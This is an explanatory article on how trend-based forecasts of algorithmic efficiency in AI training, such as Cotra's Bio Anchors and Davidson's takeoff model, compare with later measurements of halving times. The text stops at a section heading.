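# How well trend-based forecasts of algorithmic efficiency in language models have performed

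## What an efficiency gain is, and how a forecast of one is scored

Training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, takes an enormous amount of computation. The amount needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year because researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, a decline they call algorithmic progress or a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have measured such declines in AI and neighboring fields since 2013, and some forecasters have projected them forward, usually to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability.

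Forecasts that algorithmic efficiency would improve steadily have done better than forecasts of how fast it would improve. The best-known forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, assumed a gain of roughly 30 percent a year, while later estimates are nearer 200 percent. Both figures come from a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The retrospective concludes that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress, and that correcting this one rate would have brought the report's date for human-level AI very close to current expectations. That judgment depends on an estimate of the true rate, which nobody observes directly.

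### Compute, loss and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training is all the training after that, including practice on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that worked.

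Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each piece of a test document, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece, based on the text before it, and then average the results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, the score of a model that always gives equal probability to 20 candidates.

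A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the resources that went into a model. Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used version in 2022, and it is the starting point for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training text became, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also implies that more compute lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

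Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared two translation systems on one English-to-French test. The first, from 2014, was based on an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The second was the 2017 Transformer, which handles the pieces of a passage in parallel and lets each one draw directly on others. Nearly all current language models use this design. The Transformer reached the same score with 61 times less training compute, so efficiency on that test rose 61-fold in three years.

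Some writers prefer the term "software progress", because better training data can produce the same saving as a better algorithm. In a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the measured gain. The 2024 language-model study can't show whether this is right, because its method does not separate improvements in the data from improvements in how well models use it.

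Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Hernandez and Brown explain the idea by asking how much more compute researchers would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018 by simply scaling up the models of 2012. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly two- to sixfold, which together would multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 each year. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every compute budget, but some important algorithms save a larger proportion at larger budgets.

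### Halving times and annual factors

Researchers report the same rate in several ways. A halving time H is the number of months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. The annual factor g is how many times less compute a developer needs after one year:

g = 2^(12/H)

The halving time in months, H, is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor, g. A gain of 200 percent a year means an annual factor of 3, and so a halving time of about seven and a half months. A gain of 30 percent a year means a factor of 1.3.

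| Halving time | Annual factor | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.3 | 4 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |
| 2 months | 64 | about 1.1 billion |

Each of these rates corresponds to a published figure. Thirty months is close to the 2020 forecast. Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues measured about 8 months for language models. Two months is the faster of the two main results in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis of recent models.

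Halving times of 16 and 8 months give fairly similar results after a year, but after five years the faster rate means that 13 times less compute is needed than at the slower rate. A billionfold gain in five years is hard to believe, and Scher does not project one. His overall expectation for the following year was a 20-fold gain. Slower rates also become hard to believe over long periods. Ho points out in a guide for Epoch AI that a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two do not look that different as algorithms.

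Because efficiency gains compound, the same mistake about their rate produces a larger error the longer a forecast runs. If a forecaster expected a halving time of 30 months and the actual one was 8 months, the predicted gain would be too low by a factor of about 2 after one year and 45 after five. Forecasts of different ages should therefore be scored by comparing halving times or annual factors, which don't make older forecasts look worse because of their age.

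### How researchers obtain a rate

The most controlled method is to retrain old and new models to a common target. Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, and compared the compute each had used. With this method, experimenters know exactly how much compute they used and can hold most conditions constant. But it is expensive, yields few data points, and requires a target that the oldest model can reach.

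The measured gain depends on how hard the performance target is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes the algorithmic improvement look small. If the target is hard, an early model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and almost all of the improvement then looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, so Hernandez and Brown's approach tends to understate progress.

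Another approach uses models that developers have already trained. The researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it, keeps each one that used less compute than any before it, and draws a line through those models over time. The slope of the line gives the rate of efficiency gain. Scher relies on this method because it is intuitive and needs little modeling, but each line is usually based on a handful of points. When Ho and colleagues tried it as a side check, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM's performance halved every 14.9 months, and the compute needed to match GPT-2's halved every 5.9 months. These rates, both from the same dataset, are equivalent to annual efficiency gains of 1.7 times and 4.1 times.

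Short gaps between releases can produce absurd estimates of the annual gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Even without such outliers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports annual compute reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold by this method, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

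The remaining approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, with compute and date as inputs. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a test score among models of the same date, and that being a year newer adds 5 points among models of equal compute. A year of progress then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If performance is linear in the natural logarithm of compute and in the year, the halving time in years is ln 2 times the compute coefficient divided by the year coefficient. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about nine months for image classifiers this way, and Ho and colleagues later adapted the approach to language models by adding time to a scaling law.

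A fitted model uses every system in the dataset, including those that set no record, but it needs assumptions that can barely be tested with the data. Newer language models have usually also been larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of compute. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI guide that one of his papers treated all laboratories as having equally good algorithms and data at any moment, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

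### Trends, forecasts and tests

All of these methods describe the past. Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether their trend would continue. Ho and colleagues list "limited insight about future progress" among the limitations of their study, since the rate could drop if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or rise as investment grows. A fitted trend becomes a forecast only when somebody states in advance that the rate will hold or change. That person, who is often not the one who measured the trend, is responsible for whether the prediction is right.

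An out-of-sample test compares a forecast with data from after the forecast was made. Statisticians also use the term for weaker tests, such as the one Ho and colleagues ran on their model. They left out one observation at a time, refitted the model, and predicted the missing one. The predictions matched well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of around 0.91. But every observation came from 2012 to 2023, so the test supports their description of those years without showing what happened in 2024.

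A forecast is easiest to score when it fixes the quantity, the threshold, the date and the uncertainty beforehand. Scher's post is unusual in specifying all four. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year of that release, the least training compute needed to score 65 would fall to about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. A commenter who thought the method unreliable gave a similar forecast, with a central figure of 3 × 10^23 and a range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher's interval spans a factor of 100, so an outcome inside it would be weak evidence for the forecast. The outcome's distance from the central figure is more informative.

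Few forecasts in this field are so explicit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes that could be used to calibrate its methods. To compare a less explicit forecast fairly with a later estimate, we have to check whether both concern the same kind of performance and the same stages of training, and which years the estimate covers. A study of 2012 to 2023 can only partly test a forecast made in 2020, because most of its data come from before 2020.

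The outcome used to score a forecast is also an estimate, with its own error. Ho and colleagues give a central halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, the ends of that interval imply gains of about 10,000-fold and about 18-fold. A forecast of 30 months looks too slow against this interval, but the interval is too wide to show that a forecast of 12 months was wrong. Later work has not narrowed the uncertainty much. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. One reason is that developers often do not disclose their training compute. Another is that once most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, which ends a long series of comparable scores.

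Later researchers may also have measured something else. The 2024 study measured perplexity and covered only pre-training. Scher used benchmark scores, which post-training raises, but the compute figures generally left out post-training. A developer can also tune a model to popular benchmarks without improving it equally at other work. Some of the gap between Scher's 16- to 60-fold annual gain and the earlier study's threefold gain therefore comes from the change of measure, and some may be real acceleration.

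Even when the measure of performance is fixed, the estimated efficiency gain can depend on the choice of baseline. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) consider a series of modern Transformers that share a design but use successively more compute, and ask how much compute an older kind of model would need to match each one. The efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to a plainer type of Transformer. A forecaster could therefore be right about the rate relative to an old baseline while developers saw no new savings relative to the models they already had.

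A forecast may also be about either catch-up progress or progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it from release dates, scores and compute estimates. Progress at the frontier is what better algorithms contribute to capabilities that no model has yet reached. To measure it, researchers have to guess what older methods would have achieved with far more compute, usually by extrapolating a scaling law.

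Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is attainable and can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. This cut the compute needed to train a model nearly as good as BERT more than thirtyfold, but it required BERT to exist already and did not produce a better model. Frontier progress could instead be the larger of the two if extra compute alone does little to improve the best models. A forecast of when AI will first reach a new ability depends on the frontier rate, but most available measurements are of catch-up.

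## The first trend lines, from 2013 to 2020

In 2020, a forecaster looking for a rate of algorithmic progress had two main collections of measurements, neither of which covered language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles records from chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Grace used the history of ordinary algorithms as a guide to how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on software.

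The rates varied widely. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, which ran every program on the same hardware, performance rose by 5 to 15 percent a year, a pace that doubles it every 5 to 14 years. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. In chess, Go and physics simulation, hardware had improved along with software, so Grace had to estimate how much each contributed. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain around half of that gain. Overall, Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware.

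Grace warned that many of these estimates were probably optimistic, because people notice and report the problems where progress is fast. Mixed integer programming, for example, had attracted attention because of its fast progress. The SAT results show how much the choice of problems can matter, because surveys that chose their problems after the fact showed significantly faster progress than the competitions did.

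The report was also a poor guide to training compute. Most of its speed figures measure how long a finished program takes to solve a problem. Its machine-learning records measure accuracy, where progress in percentage points had slowed sharply, except in some vision tasks. Deep learning had barely begun to spread when Grace was writing. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, cautions in a summary of the report that the findings were out of date by 2017 and that machine learning in particular had sped up.

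Later forecasters mostly encountered these results in summaries. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarized them as halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the fastest SAT competition rate, a doubling in five years, is slower than that range.

### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

In May 2020 Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, published their retraining study, which measured the compute newer classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their own copy of AlexNet included the right label among its five top-ranked labels for 79.1 percent of images. They trained each newer classifier, mostly with the suggested settings of the open-source code, and recorded how many epochs, or full passes through the 1.28 million training images, it needed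 to match that score. Training compute is the operations per image multiplied by the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. With 22.5 times fewer epochs and about half the operations per image, it used 44 times less compute, the paper's headline result. Four other models held the record in between: GoogLeNet (2014) with a 4.3-fold reduction, MobileNet (2017) with 11-fold, and two versions of ShuffleNet (2017 and 2018) with 21-fold and 25-fold. The trend line is therefore based on six data points, including AlexNet.

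A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 halvings, which over the seven years from 2012 to 2019 gives a halving time of 15.4 months, close to the published 16. One table in the paper lists the period as six years, which would give 13 months, but seven fits both the dates and the published rate. The 25-fold saving reached by 2018 gives 15.5 months, so the result does not depend on EfficientNet alone. Hernandez and Brown put the gain in hardware efficiency over the same seven years at 11-fold, using the original Moore's law rate of a doubling every two years.

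The factor of 44 is more sensitive than the halving time to how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy, almost its final score, after only 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain, while the halving time would have changed much less, to about 17 months.

A choice about training settings had a larger effect. With the standard settings, many of the newer models matched AlexNet at the 31st epoch, when the schedule cut the size of the training steps tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced this sudden cut with a gradual one for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If the true overall gain were 22-fold instead of 44-fold, the halving time would be about 19 months.

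Some of the saving also came from adjusting network size rather than from new ideas. AlexNet was the right size for its own accuracy, but many later networks were built to score much higher. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to suit AlexNet's accuracy cut its compute by a factor of 2.1. Better methods still mattered a great deal. Batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale during training, had by itself allowed a 14-fold saving in reaching the accuracy of another network, Inception. But Hernandez and Brown did not remove the improvements one at a time to measure each one's contribution, and they expected the savings to combine in ways that are hard to predict.

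They also tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found that EfficientNet matched it four years later with a tenth of the compute. The paper gives a halving time of 17 months, although a tenfold gain in four years implies about 14. Either figure is close to the AlexNet result. This agreement surprised them because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy they chose.

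### Translation and games

The same paper has four comparisons from outside vision, and all of them show faster progress.

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Compute saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 15 to 16 months |
| Image classification, harder target | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10-fold | 4 years | 14 to 17 months |
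| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The 61-fold saving in translation covers the longest period. It equals 5.9 halvings in 36 months, or about one every six months. That is an annual factor of nearly 4, compared with 1.7 for image classification. Taken at face value, the paper's figures already showed in 2020 that efficiency was improving much faster in a language task than in vision, as Hernandez and Brown pointed out.

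The translation figures are weak evidence, though. Nobody retrained the older systems. For the 61-fold figure, Hernandez and Brown took an existing estimate of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, the LSTM system of 2014, and compared it with a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP used to train the smaller version of the Transformer. They used a fifth because the Transformer's developers reported that their model had passed the older score about 20 percent of the way through training. The two translation rows also aren't independent. Both end with the Transformer and use the same pair of languages, so they amount to one observation of a very successful design, measured from two starting points.

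A rate based on one big jump also depends on when the measurement ends. If translation efficiency had not improved further between 2017 and 2020, the same 61-fold gain spread over six years would have meant a halving time of 12 months. Grace's warning about selection also applies, since the Transformer's strong performance was what made it worth comparing.

The game results are even weaker evidence. Hernandez and Brown marked them as belonging to a different regime, because in each case one research group had improved its own recent system. OpenAI Five's original training lasted ten months, during which the makers of Dota 2 changed the game about every two weeks, and some of the saving in the second run came from not having to adapt to those changes. Short bursts of progress like these are a poor guide to later years. Hernandez and Brown noted that Go would need only a further threefold gain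 over the next five years to beat the rate for vision. Combined with the eightfold gain already made, that would be a 24-fold gain in six years, or a halving time of about 16 months.

The evidence available in 2020 cast doubt on applying the 16-month figure for vision to language models, but it was too thin to justify using 6 months instead. A forecaster could reasonably have treated the two figures as the ends of a range. Ajeya Cotra's forecast that year started from the vision figure and adjusted it toward slower progress. The later estimate for language models, about 8 months, falls within the 6-to-16-month range.

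### The authors' warnings about extrapolation

Hernandez and Brown were unsure whether their rates would hold for other AI tasks. They expected similar rates on tasks where researchers had invested heavily and everyone agreed that progress had been large, as was true of every task they measured. They were less confident that rates would be similar across vision, language and games. They thought the same techniques might save very little compute on certain reasoning tasks.

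They believed their method understated overall progress, because it measured only the fall in compute needed to repeat an earlier result and left out the advances that first made that result possible. Matching AlexNet with the methods that came before it might have taken a vast amount of compute, and nobody has measured how much. They guessed, for example, that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used.

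The paper counts only the compute for the final training run, not the compute used to develop the model, which biases its estimate in the other direction. EfficientNet owed much of its performance to an automated search through possible designs, and the paper leaves the compute for that search out of EfficientNet's total.

The most speculative part of the paper combines the vision result with growth in training compute. Compute for the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and multiplying that by the 25-fold efficiency gain to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This applies a rate measured on image classifiers to other kinds of system, since most of the largest experiments of 2018, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, did not classify images. The authors had called that step uncertain, but they defended it because efficiency seemed to be improving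 faster in translation and games than in vision.

Hernandez and Brown wrote that if efficiency began to double only every five years, that would be a clear sign of a slowdown. They also compared their trend, which covered 5.5 doublings, to Moore's law, which Gordon Moore proposed when chips had just 64 transistors, or six doublings, and which then held for decades. The comparison shows that a short trend can last, but Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it isn't evidence of how often short trends do.

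Despite the paper's caution, OpenAI recommended such measurements to governments in an accompanying post. It suggested that policymakers could get an accurate sense of the future cost of AI capabilities by tracking the rate of efficiency improvements.

### The vision trend, re-estimated in 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu returned to image classification in December 2022 with *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They retrained nothing. Starting from a dataset of 124 published vision models, they used the accuracy that each model's developers had originally reported and estimated its training compute, usually from its design and the length of its training. They then fitted this formula:

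P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(training compute)

P is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with its first guess. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. A model can therefore do badly because it has too little compute or too little data, and better algorithms can help with either. Nearly all of the measured improvement was in the use of compute. The yearly improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

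The fitted values of 0.154 for c and 0.159 for b give a halving time (ln 2 × c / b, in years) of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 9 months, the average over many resampled versions of their dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. These limits correspond to annual improvement factors of about 10 and 1.4. They also describe the improvement as 101 percent a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it is equivalent to an annual factor of 2.7 rather than 2.

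The central estimate is almost twice as fast as the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown, but 16 months lies well inside the new interval, and Erdil and Besiroglu call the two results consistent. They offer two reasons for the difference. One is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, but their own appendix gives this explanation little support. It lists the halving times that their fitted model implies for different accuracy targets:

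| Accuracy target (first guess correct) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

AlexNet scored about 63 percent on this measure, and near that level the model still gives a halving time of between 7 and 8 months. The choice of target greatly affects the estimate at 88 percent, which is slightly above what the best models without extra training data had achieved. But it can't explain why one study found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's level and the other found about half that. The ResNet-50 comparison from 2020 supports this, since a harder target did not produce a clearly faster rate.

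The other reason they give is that Hernandez and Brown ran old models on modern software, so AlexNet benefited from years of improvement in the code libraries that run neural networks on graphics chips. This too seems unlikely to have had a large effect, because faster libraries let a chip perform more operations per second but don't reduce the number of operations, which Hernandez and Brown counted and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for most of their models.

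Differences in the data may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models designed by automated search, which would seem to rule out EfficientNet, the last point on the earlier trend line. They also excluded later reimplementations, which made up nearly all of Hernandez and Brown's data. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval is also wide enough that part of the gap could be noise.

The two studies cover many of the same years, so the later one is mainly a second measurement of past progress and only to a small degree an out-of-sample test of the 16-month trend. It also cannot show whether progress was steady, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate. Most of their models came from the later years, and they had too few early ones to estimate a separate rate for each period. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was actually constant.

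### What forecasters expected of the trend

Shortly before this estimate appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute collected explicit forecasts of the vision trend in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). One question was by what factor training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. From the superforecasters' median answers, Hadshar calculated a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 19 months, between those two dates.

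That is a little slower than the 2020 trend and less than half as fast as the 2022 estimate. The ranges in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) convert to halving times of roughly 18 to 40 months for the superforecasters and 16 to 24 months for the experts. The fastest rate in either range was about the rate Hernandez and Brown had already measured, and most participants expected a slowdown. Their teams argued that developers were concentrating on very large models instead of efficient ones, that there might be a hard minimum on the compute needed to train a good classifier, and that very high growth rates seldom last. One team found no submissions on the public leaderboard OpenAI had set up for efficiency records.

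The lack of submissions also makes the forecast hard to score, because a series of records depends on people continuing to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes and gives no result for ImageNet efficiency. Participants underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks it does discuss. Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This is a reason to prefer the 16-month trend to the participants' slower forecast, but not a strong one, because the algorithm did well partly on quantities that change slowly.

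## The compute-based forecasts of 2020 and 2023

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's review *Biological Anchors*. Her target was transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's summary. Cotra first estimated how much compute would be needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime to that of all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce this requirement, and how fast falling prices and rising budgets would increase the compute a developer could buy. The forecast date is the year when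 a developer can afford the required compute. Cotra weighted the comparisons to produce a spread of dates, with a median around 2050.

Efficiency was one of three growth rates in this calculation. Over 30 years, a halving every 2.5 years reduces the requirement about 4,000-fold, while a halving every 16 months reduces it about 6 million-fold.

### How Cotra arrived at two to three years

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, with its halving time of 16 months. She also took from their paper a trend in mixed integer programming, an older field. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. That series was three times as long as the one for vision, but it measured solving time rather than training compute.

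She chose not to examine Grace's 2013 survey in detail because it was old and contained little about training compute. Instead, she relied on Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra expected the compute needed to train a transformative model to fall more slowly than these figures suggested. The measured problems were narrow and had clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the scores. Because nobody had trained a transformative model, researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute it needed, and efficiency gains would have to carry over from image classifiers or language models. Halving the total might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She lengthened the halving times based on her own judgment, and warned that many readers would want to change her numbers and that some would adjust them in the opposite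 direction.

Her assumptions differed from one biological comparison, or anchor, to the next:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
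| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The horizon is how long a model has to process each data point in training, from a few seconds to months. The halving times convert to annual efficiency gains of 1.2 to 1.4 times, and later comparisons use a single value of 1.3. The last column gives a second forecast, the limit on total efficiency gains. Cotra assumed that the gains would eventually run out, and she put the limit at or near 1,000-fold for most anchors.

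Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Of the four main components of her model (the 2020 requirement, efficiency, compute prices and spending), she had spent the least time on efficiency. Her halving times cover only steady, incremental progress. She separately considered the chance of a breakthrough that would make an otherwise impossible training run feasible.

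### Davidson's takeoff model and the Direct Approach

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements but allowed for larger budgets and for AI systems helping with AI research. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, was 2043. He put the comparable date from Cotra's model at 2053.

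Efficiency in Davidson's model depends on research spending. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative spending grew by 25 percent a year, efficiency would grow by about 31 percent a year, doubling every 2.2 years, and it would grow faster once AI systems took over some of the research. To calculate the 1.25 figure, he used Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years as the historical rate of efficiency growth.

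Davidson knew that this was slower than the measured rates. He wrote that most evidence from specific domains suggested a doubling every one to two years. He called 2.5 years a conservative assumption for AGI and calculated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. When discussing how quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence, he wrote that software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year. His slower rate thus came entirely from Cotra's argument, which he had no measurement to support, that gains on measured tasks would only partly carry over to AGI.

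In 2023, Epoch AI used a different method, which it called the Direct Approach. Its researchers extrapolated the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate the compute needed to reach a particular loss. At that loss, a human judge would have to read text at least about as long as a scientific manuscript before reliably telling the model's writing from an expert's. The researchers regarded the result as a soft upper bound and lowered it somewhat to get a central estimate.

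For efficiency, they began with Erdil and Besiroglu's result for image classifiers, which they expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or an annual factor of 2.5, with an 80 percent interval of about 1.8 to 6. They multiplied the 0.4 by an adjustment for the difference between vision and transformative AI, based on a poll of their own staff. The median adjustment was about 0.66, so the staff, like Cotra, expected slower progress for transformative AI. Together the two figures imply an annual factor of about 1.8.

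The technical appendix gives a different baseline, 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, which would make the annual factor about 2.3. The baseline's 80 percent interval is the same as in an earlier staff poll, which Epoch AI says it replaced with the vision estimate in July 2023, so the appendix was probably out of date. With either baseline, Epoch AI's central assumption was well above Cotra and Davidson's 1.3. Epoch AI also capped future gains, with a median cap of more than 100,000-fold relative to 2023.

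The Direct Approach gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Faster efficiency growth explains only part of the two-decade difference from Cotra's forecast, since Epoch AI also used a different compute requirement and different spending projections.

### The report card and the retrospective

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model that replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's newer measurements. Under Davidson's settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Crox put the measured growth at about 12-fold a year, combining four- to fivefold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain in efficiency. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' work on language models.

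Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, drew on this report card in February 2026 to explain why Cotra's date had come out so late. His comparison has six rows, all in annual multiples:

| Quantity | Cotra's forecast | Later estimate, Alexander | Later estimate, Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | about 1.4 | close to the forecast | 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | about 1.3 | close to the forecast | 1.35 to 1.6 |
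| Length of training runs | left out | some growth | no separate figure |
| Physical compute | about 1.8 | 3.6 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 | 10.7 | about 12 |

The spending forecast is the number Alexander uses to explain his units, and the compute-per-dollar forecast is converted from Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years. The forecasts for physical and effective compute come from multiplying the rows above them.

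Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but that the real figure was 10.7. The 3.6 appears to be a slip, because he also gives it as the later estimate for physical compute alone, and multiplying it by 3.0 gives his 10.7 after rounding. Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4, which is close to the 2.5 that Crox found in Davidson's settings. The annual growth multiple for effective compute was therefore more than four times the forecast multiple, rather than the three times that Alexander's figures imply.

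The correction also reduces the share of the error that comes from efficiency. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices but "got killed on algorithmic progress". But if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and Cotra expected about 1.8-fold, she underestimated its annual growth by a factor of 2, not much less than the factor of 2.3 for efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about 56 percent of the total shortfall. Crox's totals for Davidson give 53 percent. Longer training runs could explain some of the unexpected growth in physical compute, but Crox's estimate that spending grew 2.5-fold a year suggests that budgets mattered more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also concludes that both compute and algorithms had progressed faster than Davidson expected.

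### Dividing the efficiency error

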